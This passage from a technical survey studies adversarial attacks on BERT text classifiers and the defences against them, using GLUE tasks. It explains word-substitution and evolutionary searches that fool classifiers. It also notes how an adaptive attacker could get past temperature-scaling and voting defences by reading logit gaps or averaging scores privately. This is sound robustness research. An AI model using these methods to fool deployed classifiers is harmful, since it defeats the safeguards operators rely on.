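The result concerns text unlike the fine-tuning data. In the comparison of MRPC, SST-2 and QNLI, BERT is instead tested on altered text of the same kind it was fine-tuned on, such as news for MRPC and film reviews for SST-2. A domain effect there would have to come from the subject matter itself or from how well it matches the pretraining text. BERT's pretraining included Wikipedia, the source of QNLI, which might help explain QNLI's low rate under the grammatical attack. ELMo's results count against a simple version of this idea, since its pretraining text was mostly news, like MRPC, yet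 MRPC was its most vulnerable task.

Vulnerability can also differ between datasets in the same domain. SST-2 and IMDB both ask for the sentiment of film reviews, but an SST-2 text averages 19 words and an IMDB review 268. In Liu and colleagues' results, TextFooler succeeded 88.4% of the time on SST-2 and 74.2% on IMDB, even though IMDB has the smaller training set. This 14-point gap is more than twice the gap between any two GLUE tasks under the same attack. Text length may not explain it, because the original TextFooler results show nearly equal success rates for short MR sentences (87%) and IMDB reviews (85%).

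More research has measured how a change of domain affects performance without an attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), a BERT-based classifier trained on IMDB scored 83.60% on other IMDB reviews and 73.64% on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Both sets are film reviews, so even a change of source within one subject can lower the score by about ten points. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and similar models with older models on seven datasets with realistic changes of this kind. The pretrained models lost substantially less accuracy, and more varied pretraining data could reduce the loss further.

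A training method that helps with unfamiliar text may not help against attacks. Nookala and colleagues note that earlier work found prompt-based training on a few examples more robust than full fine-tuning when the source of the text changes. In their own tests on AdvGLUE, the prompt-based method LM-BFF showed no such advantage. Its average accuracy fell by 36.9%, compared with 35.3% for full fine-tuning, and each method had the larger percentage drop on three of the six evaluation sets.

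None of these studies cuts the SST-2 or QNLI training set to MRPC's size and runs a new attack on the resulting BERT models. None compares robustness across news, film reviews and Wikipedia text with equal amounts of training data, either. The claims that BERT is less robust on MRPC because the dataset is small, or more robust on QNLI because the text comes from Wikipedia, are therefore untested. A proper test would keep the number of weight updates fixed, repeat each run with several seeds and report each label separately. It should also use MRPC's 1,725 test pairs, because the 408 development pairs can't reliably show a difference of less than about five points.

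## CoLA, where an edit can change the right answer

The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, so an edit that damages the grammar of an acceptable sentence also changes its correct label. A classifier that then switches from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" is right, but a study that keeps the original label counts the switch as an error.

The CoLA training set labels the sentence "The jeweller inscribed the ring with the name" acceptable. The table shows three invented edits to it.

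| Edit | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the verb | The jeweller the ring with the name. | Unacceptable |
| Replace the verb with "wrote" | The jeweller wrote the ring with the name. | Unacceptable |
| Replace the verb with "engraved" | The jeweller engraved the ring with the name. | Acceptable |

A word-substitution attack could well replace "inscribed" with "wrote", which is close in meaning and has the same tense and part of speech. But "write a ring with a name" is ungrammatical (the correct form is "write a name on a ring"), so only the "engraved" version could be an adversarial example.

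Real attacks often use clumsier substitutes. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) shows a film-review sentence in which TextFooler replaced "rewarded" with a supposed synonym in a different tense, making the sentence ungrammatical. An error like that can leave the sentiment of a review unchanged, but it would change the correct CoLA label from "acceptable" to "unacceptable".

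The usual checks that an edit preserves meaning don't help much on CoLA, because an edit can change the meaning completely and keep the label. With a new subject, "The plumber inscribed the ring with the name" is about someone else but is just as acceptable. Adding errors to an unacceptable sentence usually leaves it unacceptable, but changing a single word can make it acceptable, as when "many evidence was provided" becomes "much evidence was provided".

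CoLA's sentences are unusually sensitive to small edits because linguists wrote them to isolate one point of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues note that the unacceptable sentences tend to be as similar as possible to acceptable ones. For example, the corpus includes both "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast". Earlier researchers generated unacceptable sentences automatically by deleting or inserting words or changing verb endings, much the same edits that robustness studies apply.

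This sensitivity is probably one reason Wang and colleagues left CoLA out of AdvGLUE. CoLA's short sentences also make automatic attacks harder. They average about nine words, so a 15% limit on changed words allows only one change.

### Scores against the original labels

Neerudu and colleagues included CoLA in their comparison of random edits but do not mention relabelling the edited sentences. BERT's MCC on the unedited sentences was 0.564. For each edit, the table shows the share of its MCC that each model kept, the MCC this implies for BERT, and the edit's probable effect on an acceptable sentence.

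| Edit | BERT: share kept | BERT: implied MCC | GPT-2: share kept | Probable effect on an acceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop verbs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | Nearly always makes it unacceptable |
| Swap words | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.16 | Usually makes it unacceptable |
| Change characters | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.29 | Depends on whether spelling counts |
| Drop nouns | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Usually makes it unacceptable |
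| Drop last word | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.45 | Varies |
| Drop first word | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.75 | Varies |
| Add words | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.92 | Often makes it unacceptable |
| Switch gender | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Usually leaves it acceptable |

Even a nearly perfect classifier could keep only 5% of its clean score, though that looks like a collapse. Suppose a test set has 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences, and an edit removes every verb. The next table gives invented predictions before and after the edit, grouped by original label.

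| Original label | Clean text: predicted acceptable | Clean text: predicted unacceptable | Verbs removed: predicted acceptable | Verbs removed: predicted unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 640 | 60 | 16 | 684 |
| Unacceptable | 120 | 180 | 4 | 296 |

With "acceptable" as the positive label, the MCC on clean text is

(640 × 180 − 120 × 60) / √(760 × 700 × 300 × 240) = 0.55.

After the edit, it is

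(16 × 296 − 4 × 684) / √(20 × 700 × 300 × 980) = 0.03.

The classifier keeps about 6% of its MCC and matches the original labels on 31% of the altered sentences. But if a sentence without a verb is always unacceptable, the classifier is right about 980 of the 1,000 altered sentences. Its MCC is near zero only because it now rejects nearly every sentence. Even if all 20 sentences it still accepts were originally labeled acceptable, the MCC would be only 0.09.

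A classifier whose predictions did not change would keep 100% of its MCC and appear perfectly robust. But it would still label 760 verbless sentences acceptable, so its true accuracy would be 24%.

The same problem affects the comparison between models. Neerudu and colleagues describe GPT-2 as the most robust model on CoLA, and it keeps a larger share of its score than BERT under seven of the eight edits. But when an edit makes most sentences unacceptable, GPT-2 may keep more of its score because it detects fewer of the errors the edit introduced.

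### Which drops count as failures

We can learn almost nothing about BERT's weaknesses from the results for dropped verbs, dropped nouns and swapped words. An MCC near zero would result whether BERT rejected the damaged sentences, accepted everything or guessed, and we would need the number of predictions under each label to know which it did.

Dropping the first or last word of a sentence only sometimes makes it unacceptable. "They can sing" becomes "They can", which is fine as an answer to a question, but "The jeweller inscribed the ring with the" is unfinished. Part of BERT's drop in performance may therefore be real error, but the published ratio can't show how much.

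At the rate used, character changes alter roughly four letters in a nine-word sentence. If acceptability concerns only grammar and readers can recover the words, the original labels mostly hold, and keeping only 14% of the MCC is a serious failure. But CoLA's rules do not settle whether a misspelled sentence keeps its label. Warstadt and colleagues excluded examples that relied on invented words and limited the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in a large British corpus, so the training data contain few misspellings. Some changes also produce a different real word, as when "sings" becomes "sinks".

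The high ratio for added words may conceal errors. An irrelevant word at the end of a sentence often makes it unacceptable, in which case BERT should not have kept 85% of its score. However, the edit adds only 10% of a sentence's word count, which is less than one word for an average CoLA sentence. Depending on the rounding, many sentences may not have changed at all.

Switching gendered words is the only one of the eight edits that leaves most of the original labels correct, and it made BERT lose about 5% of its MCC. Even this small loss may include some correct answers that were marked wrong. CoLA contains many examples about pronouns, and changing "He hurt himself" to "He hurt herself" makes the sentence unacceptable.

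### Shuffled words

Shuffling words makes the contrast between CoLA and the other tasks much clearer. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six binary GLUE tasks. For each model, they kept only the examples it classified correctly, with equal numbers for each label, and then reordered the words in one sentence of each example. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and always giving the same label would score 50%. The table shows accuracy after each change, measured against the original labels and averaged over the three models.

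| Task | Single words shuffled (%) | Three-word groups shuffled (%) | Two nouns swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

Pham and colleagues report that the CoLA classifiers called most shuffled sentences "unacceptable", which matches the original label for half of the examples. Since shuffled sentences are nearly always unacceptable, the classifiers were not guessing, and their true accuracy must be far higher than 50.7%. BERT's low score for swapped words in the previous comparison probably also came largely from correctly rejecting sentences that the swaps had made unacceptable.

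On the other five tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions did not change after scrambling. This stability is a weakness because most of these tasks have a label that fits a meaningless sentence. Pham and colleagues treat "not equivalent" on MRPC and "does not contain the answer" on QNLI as ways to reject the input, since a scrambled sentence is not a paraphrase of anything and a scrambled question has no answer. A classifier that always chose these labels would score 50%.

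The accuracies also limit how often the models could have rejected shuffled text. On MRPC, 16.1% of the predictions changed. Even if every change was from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", only 32% of the paraphrase pairs were affected, so the models still classified at least 68% of them as equivalent. The same calculation for QNLI gives at least 79%.

In the notation used earlier for adversarial examples, these errors have

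c(x′) ≠ c(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

Here the edit changes the correct label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A test that counts only changed predictions would miss all of these errors.

In one QNLI example, swapping two nouns changed the question from how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions. A RoBERTa classifier still judged that the same sentence contained the answer, with a confidence of 0.99.

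Noun swaps are harder to interpret for CoLA. "The ring inscribed the jeweller with the name" has normal word order, but CoLA labels some sentences unacceptable because their verb needs a living subject and doesn't have one. The 71.8% could therefore include both real errors and correct rejections, and only relabelling the swapped sentences could separate them.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) used crowdworkers to check that shuffled text is meaningless. The workers judged 94% of shuffled sentences invalid, compared with 8% of unaltered ones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still kept its original prediction on 80.4% of shuffled MRPC examples and 84.8% of shuffled SST-2 examples. Its confidence averaged about 98% on MRPC and 99% on SST-2 across all the kinds of damage tested, so a warning for low-confidence predictions would seldom catch these inputs.

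The criticism is weakest for SST-2, which has no label for a meaningless review. Most people would guess that "'s thrilling film are performances the" is praise. Pham and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people can often understand scrambled sentences.

They also examined how the models perform without word order. For each SST-2 review, they identified the word most important to a RoBERTa classifier's prediction. When a standard sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time.

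For QNLI, they looked at RoBERTa's attention heads, the parallel self-attention operations within each layer. Of the 144 heads, 15 mainly linked similar words in the question and the sentence. Switching off those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the model had classified correctly, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. An attacker who replaces a sentiment word or breaks a match between two texts attacks the same cues.

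Extra training can reduce this insensitivity. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on a task resembling CoLA, telling real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and then fine-tuned it as usual. The share of MRPC predictions that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 83.9% to 72.9%, while average clean accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 87.3%. The experiment tested shuffled text, not deliberate attacks, so it does not show that such a model would be harder to fool.

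### Word strings that BERT accepts

An attacker can avoid the labelling problem by looking instead for clearly unacceptable text that the classifier accepts. In *EFSG*, Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020) built a black-box attack of this kind that uses the classifier's scores, and tested it on CoLA and MRPC.

For CoLA, the search starts with nine random words from the training data and makes 5,000 copies, each with a random word replaced. The classifier scores every copy, and strings with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. To make a child, the search fills each position with the word at that position in one of two parents, picked at random, and then replaces one word. Di Giovanni and Brambilla ran this for 125 generations, or about 625,000 queries, far more than the word-substitution attacks need.

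A string counted as a success only if its score for "acceptable" exceeded 0.975, a level that 75% of the acceptable training sentences reach. One such string was "resigned luscious students sang the phrase sick taste alex", which scored 0.990. An extended search can find nonsense that BERT accepts with high confidence, even if BERT rejects almost any random shuffle. Several of the published strings contain a well-formed core such as "students sang the phrase", which may explain why the classifier accepts them.

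The strings also transfer well. Di Giovanni and Brambilla built strings against one BERT-base model and tested them on other models, which made the following share of errors.

| Model tested | CoLA (%) | MRPC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned again | 99 | 97 |
| BERT-large | 84 | 77 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 46 |
| BERT-base after adversarial training | 46 | 45 |

The figures for the last two models overstate their robustness. When Di Giovanni and Brambilla ran a new search directly against each model on CoLA, RoBERTa gave the resulting strings even higher average scores than BERT-base did. The adversarially trained model had learned to reject many strings from earlier searches, but a new search fooled it about as easily as it fooled the original model.

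MRPC was harder to attack. For this task, the search keeps one real sentence fixed and evolves a second string to find one that the classifier labels as equivalent. It failed for three of six further fixed sentences against BERT-base, and it produced no successful strings against BERT-large, RoBERTa or the adversarially trained model.

Nobody labelled the evolved strings, because Di Giovanni and Brambilla assumed that random collections of words are unacceptable. The samples they print support this assumption. But the search favours strings that the classifier rates as grammatical, so a few may be acceptable sentences, and a human check would make the error rates more reliable.

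*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses CoLA as one of seven datasets for an attack on groups of prompted language models that debate the answer, not on fine-tuned classifiers. The attack adds an optimised string to the prompt and uses access to only one of the models.

### Tests that keep track of the label

A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". Because both labels are known, the pair can be used to test whether a model's prediction changes when it should. Yin and colleagues cite a collection of these pairs covering 67 patterns of English grammar.

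There are two ways to score a pair. In a forced choice, a classifier passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. If it gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for "acceptable", it passes, even though it would label both acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues chose single-sentence judgments for CoLA, which would count the second label as an error. This stricter score is closer to how people would use a fine-tuned classifier.

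Minimal pairs test whether a classifier reacts to real errors. Testing whether its predictions are stable requires rewrites that preserve acceptability, such as replacing one name with another or "inscribed" with "engraved". An attack could search among such rewrites for the most damaging one, but native speakers would have to check them, since a verb that looks equivalent may not fit the same construction.

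That check needs a control group of unaltered sentences. Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 13% of them. If a study showed readers only the altered sentences, about 13 in 100 might seem to have changed label even if the edits had no effect. This disagreement also limits the score one can reasonably expect from a classifier. Individually, the students averaged an MCC of 0.697, not far above the 0.605 that BERT-large reached on the GLUE test set.

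Yin and colleagues also tested whether BERT's internal vectors contain the information needed to detect an error. For each of the eight kinds of learner error in their attacks, they took 10,000 sentences from a large text corpus and put one or two errors into half of them. They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer to tell the altered sentences from the clean ones.

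| Measure | BERT: input vectors (%) | BERT: best layer (%) | RoBERTa: best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects that a sentence contains an error | 64.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 |
| Locates the error | 48.6 | 79.3 | 80.3 |

The figures are averages over the eight kinds of error, and guessing would detect 50%. The small classifier was never trained on the positions of the errors. It was counted as locating an error if one of the two words it weighted most heavily was wrong. BERT's middle layers were best at detection, and word-order errors were the hardest to detect.

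In a related test, Yin and colleagues hid words near an error and measured how much the error lowered the probability BERT assigned to the correct word. Changing "this group of people" to "these group of people" lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41, but barely changed the probabilities of most other nearby words. BERT's predictions thus reflect the specific mismatch between "these" and "group".

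Some errors in these tests do not clearly violate grammar. One pair from the student essays treats "the nuclear reactor" as a mistake for "a nuclear reactor", but the sentence is acceptable with either article when read alone. The probes insert articles from the same list of alternatives, so some sentences counted as wrong may be fine, and even a perfect judge of acceptability would score below 100%.

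The probes also use random errors and pretrained BERT with frozen weights. They show that BERT encodes much of the information a CoLA classifier needs, but they don't show that fine-tuning uses it well or that the classifier would withstand an attacker. To measure that, a study could fine-tune BERT on CoLA, search for the most damaging rewrites that native speakers still accept, and report errors separately for acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

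## Defences and how well they hold

Most defences for BERT classifiers change only the fine-tuning step. The best-known family is adversarial training, in which a developer looks for input changes that raise the model's error and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. Searching for harmful word swaps in every training text is slow, so many methods instead shift the embeddings, the vectors that BERT looks up for its tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so the developer can use gradients to find harmful shifts, as attackers do with images.

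### Adversarial training on embeddings

Let X be the embeddings of a text, y its label and f_θ the classifier with weights θ. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training adds a shift δ to the embeddings and solves

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y)].

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift, and ε is the maximum length allowed. The inner maximization finds the permitted shift that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low under that shift. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps that raise the loss, shrinking δ whenever its length exceeds ε. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through BERT, while ordinary fine-tuning needs only one such pass per update.

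Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, made better use of these passes. A backward pass that gives the gradient for the shift also gives the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. For each batch of training texts, FreeLB runs this loop:

1. Choose a small random shift δ and set a running total of weight gradients to zero.
2. Compute the loss on X + δ, and run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for δ.
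3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the total, where K is the planned number of passes.
4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrink it if it is now longer than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once, using the total.

With K = 3, the model learns from three versions of each text: one with the random shift, one after a single harmful step and one after two such steps. In PGD training, the model learns only from the final version.

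Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalise a change in the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Their method minimises

L(θ) + λ × R(θ),

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and R(θ) is the average over training texts of the largest value that

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

can reach when the embeddings shift by at most ε. P holds the label probabilities for the original embeddings and Q those for the shifted ones. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the labels. If a shift moves the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12, the two divergences add up to 0.004. If it moves them to 0.70 and 0.30, they add up to 0.27, so large swings cost far more than small ones.

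SMART also penalises each update according to how far it moves the model's predictions from those made with a running average of its earlier weights. This discourages large updates that would overwrite what BERT learned in pretraining.

### Gains on clean text

Both methods raise BERT-base's scores on most unaltered GLUE tasks. Zhu and colleagues report test-set scores and compare them with the original BERT results. Jiang and colleagues report development-set scores and compare them with a baseline they retrained themselves.

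| Task and metric | BERT, test | FreeLB, test | BERT, development | SMART, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, accuracy (%) | 84.8 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| CoLA, MCC × 100 | 52.1 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| SST-2, accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| QNLI, accuracy (%) | 90.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| RTE, accuracy (%) | 66.4 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 71.2 |

The largest gains are on small tasks, where BERT overfits most easily, but FreeLB lowered accuracy on MRPC. SMART's gain on MRPC is about 15 of the 408 development pairs, and scores on tasks this small vary considerably with the random seed.

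None of these figures measures resistance to an attack. Zhu and colleagues say they are studying generalisation rather than security. In their one robustness test, they used RoBERTa-large and searched for the embedding shift that raised the loss most. FreeLB reduced the median rise in loss on MRPC from 0.0102 to 0.0036, but an attacker who can only enter text cannot apply such a shift.

### Why a small shift is not a word swap

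Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and its nearest real substitute, "decent", at (0.6, 0.5). The distance between them is 0.5. If ε is 0.1, adversarial training covers only the points within 0.1 of "good", and no other word is among them. The model learns to resist perturbed embeddings that correspond to no text, but it is not trained on the swap from "good" to "decent".

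When ε, the limit on the size of δ, is small, an adversary that perturbs embeddings and one that edits text can each make changes that the other cannot. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger because it can make changes that text does not allow, which would be true if δ had no limit. Misspellings are even harder for the embedding adversary to reproduce, because they often change the number of tokens, and shifting the original vectors cannot do that.

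Defences help much less in tests with real attacks than the embedding test suggests. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base with several defences and ran TextFooler and TextBugger on the full test sets of SST-2 and MRPC. Their SST-2 training set has 6,920 whole sentences, about a tenth the size of GLUE's. TAVAT is a variant of adversarial training that limits the shift separately for each token.

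| Training method | SST-2: clean (%) | SST-2: TextFooler (%) | SST-2: TextBugger (%) | MRPC: clean (%) | MRPC: TextFooler (%) | MRPC: TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 84.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 84.1 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 85.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| TAVAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 |

On SST-2, FreeLB lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 93% to 91%. On MRPC the rate fell further, from 97% to 87%, but accuracy under attack was still far below the 68% that always giving the same answer would score. Because of the extra passes, PGD training took 10.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning with RoBERTa-base on MRPC, and FreeLB took 3.1 times as long. SMART lowered BERT-large's average score on the altered text in AdvGLUE.

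### Flooding-X and overconfidence

A cheaper approach avoids adversarial examples altogether and stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Liu and colleagues based Flooding-X on an earlier method called flooding, which replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. Above b, this is the same as J and training proceeds as usual. Below b, the slope reverses, so the next update raises the loss. With b = 0.05, a batch whose loss is 0.02 gets a modified loss of 0.08, and the update pushes its ordinary loss back up.

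The loss then hovers around b while the weights keep moving. Liu and colleagues show what happens when a step down follows directly on a step up, or the reverse. To a close approximation, the pair of steps changes the weights by

−(η²/2) × ∇‖g‖²,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss and ∇‖g‖² is the direction in which the gradient's squared length grows fastest. The model therefore drifts towards regions where the gradient is small and the loss is flat. Flatness with respect to the weights does not guarantee that a new word will leave the prediction unchanged. However, Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the embeddings of SST-2 texts, and the loss changed most smoothly in the model trained with Flooding-X.

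A slight change in the flood level b can greatly alter robustness. The original flooding method searches for a good value by trial and error. Flooding-X instead checks whether the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. While they do, an update for one batch tends to help the others. Once they begin to conflict, the model is starting to memorise individual batches, so Flooding-X sets b to the training loss just before that point.

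Liu and colleagues found Flooding-X the best of the defences they tested against TextFooler on SST-2 and MRPC. On QNLI, its after-attack accuracy was 0.2 points below PGD's, a difference of fewer than two of the 800 test examples. They say it raises BERT's accuracy under attack by 100% to 400%, but the starting point is low, and a 400% increase from 5% gives 25%.

Wang and Lin found smaller benefits and tested two other ways of reducing overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the model on softer targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a constant during training, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

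| Training method | SST-2: clean (%) | SST-2: TextFooler (%) | SST-2: TextBugger (%) | MRPC: clean (%) | MRPC: TextFooler (%) | MRPC: TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 84.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8 | 11.6 | 30.4 | 82.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | 84.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 | 83.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
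| Temperature scaling (TTSO) | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 83.8 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Temperature scaling with entropy (TTSO++) | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 83.5 | 42.5 | 40.9 |

Wang and Lin's conclusion that Flooding-X consistently does worse than the other defences is too strong for BERT. On SST-2, Flooding-X withstood TextFooler slightly better than PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT did. Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs and Wang and Lin for four, which may explain part of their disagreement. Flooding has no effect until the loss falls to the flood level, so a shorter run leaves it less time to act.

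### Whether temperature scaling hides the signal

Temperature scaling has by far the best results in the table, but the attacks may have failed for lack of information. With two labels, let g be the gap between the score of the predicted label and the score of the other label. At temperature T, the probability of the predicted label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

Wang and Lin trained with T = 10, so the model needs a gap of 20 to reach a probability of 0.88, whereas ordinary training needs a gap of 2. If the finished classifier drops the division by 10, a gap of 20 gives a probability of 0.999999998. An edit that narrows the gap to 15 brings an attacker closer to changing the prediction, but it lowers the probability by only 0.0000003.

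TextFooler ranks words and chooses substitutes by how much each change lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and rounding can erase very small drops. An attacker who expected the defence could instead use the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. This recovers the gap between their logits, so the attacker could still detect a fall from 20 to 15.

Wang and Lin cite Raina and colleagues (2024), who call the problem an "illusion of robustness" and proposed training with a high temperature to gain true robustness. But Wang and Lin's main results come from TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings, which do not adapt to the defence. BGE-M3, a second model they tested, needed more queries to attack once it had this training, with TextFooler's average on MRPC rising from 152 to 380. The increase could mean that the model was truly harder to fool, or that the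 attack was searching without a useful signal. Rerunning the attack with the score gap instead of the probability would distinguish the two explanations.

TTSO++, the version that Wang and Lin introduce, sets the temperature for each text to

T = 10 + 0.5 × H,

where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. For two labels, H is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. A change this small can hardly account for a dependable improvement, and the lead of 1.6 points over TTSO on SST-2 under TextFooler is within what a different seed might produce.

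The 42% accuracy on MRPC may also include pairs in which a swap changed the correct label. Nobody checked the altered pairs, and if the label did change, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong but is scored as correct.

IM-BERT, a 2025 defence, raised BERT's score on AdvGLUE. The benchmark's examples are fixed, so this result does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

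### Defences under equal attack limits

Researchers who introduce a defence often choose their own attack settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, built a benchmark called TextDefender that applies the same settings to every defence. An attack may consider at most 50 substitutes per word, must keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and may query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text. It may change up to 30% of the words in AG News texts and up to 10% in the longer IMDB reviews. Neither dataset is in GLUE, but all the models are fine-tuned versions of BERT.

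Training on generated adversarial text is one defence, but it barely helped against misspellings when Pruthi and colleagues tried it. The added examples are real text, unlike embedding shifts, but they carry the flaws of the attack that generated them. *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (2022) warns that unnatural examples can distort the training data and lower both clean accuracy and robustness. It proposes learning a weight for each clean example, which avoids attacking the whole training set.

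The table gives accuracy on clean text and under two of the three attacks in the comparison. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, so accuracies near 50% have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

| Defence | AG News: clean (%) | AG News: TextFooler (%) | AG News: BERT-Attack (%) | IMDB: clean (%) | IMDB: TextFooler (%) | IMDB: BERT-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
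| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Generated adversarial text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

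FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the limit ε and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step has a fixed length, so the number of steps determines how far the shift can go. When they raised ε in FreeLB from 0.01 to 1 on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. This fits the explanation that the usual limit is too small for the shift to reach other words. It also suggests that Wang and Lin's test understates what FreeLB can do, because they took only five steps of length 0.03.

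Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB and clearly worse than RanMASK, so its lead does not hold for every attack. Tuning may also account for part of that lead. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack for different numbers of steps when developing FreeLB++, but took the other defences' settings from the original papers.

Training on generated text worked well on AG News but hardly helped against BERT-Attack on IMDB. IMDB's reviews are long, so an attacker has many combinations to try, and the added examples can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

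ASCC trains on mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms, so it covers the space between real words. This requires a list of synonyms, and the attacker may use a different one. When Li and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. A real defender cannot count on knowing the attacker's list, so published results that assume a shared list are too optimistic.

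### Voting and the attacker's feedback

SAFER and RanMASK classify many random variants of a text and combine the results. SAFER swaps words for random synonyms, and RanMASK replaces random words with BERT's mask token. The figures above come from averaging the model's raw scores over the variants. Counting each variant's predicted label as one vote gives much higher accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News.

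| Defence | Clean (%) | Averaged scores, under attack (%) | Votes, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

The gain from voting comes largely from hiding changes in probability from the attacker. Suppose all 100 variants of a review are labelled "positive", each with a probability of 0.95, and changing one word lowers those probabilities to 0.80. An average would show the drop, but the vote is still 100 to 0, so TextFooler discards a substitution that might have succeeded together with others.

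Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores rather than voting when researchers want to show that a defence works, because the literature had no effective attack on voting systems. Voting still makes a real service harder to attack for anyone who sees only the vote counts. But an attacker with a copy of the underlying classifier can privately average its scores and use the averages to guide the search for adversarial inputs, which removes much of that protection.

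### What a guarantee covers

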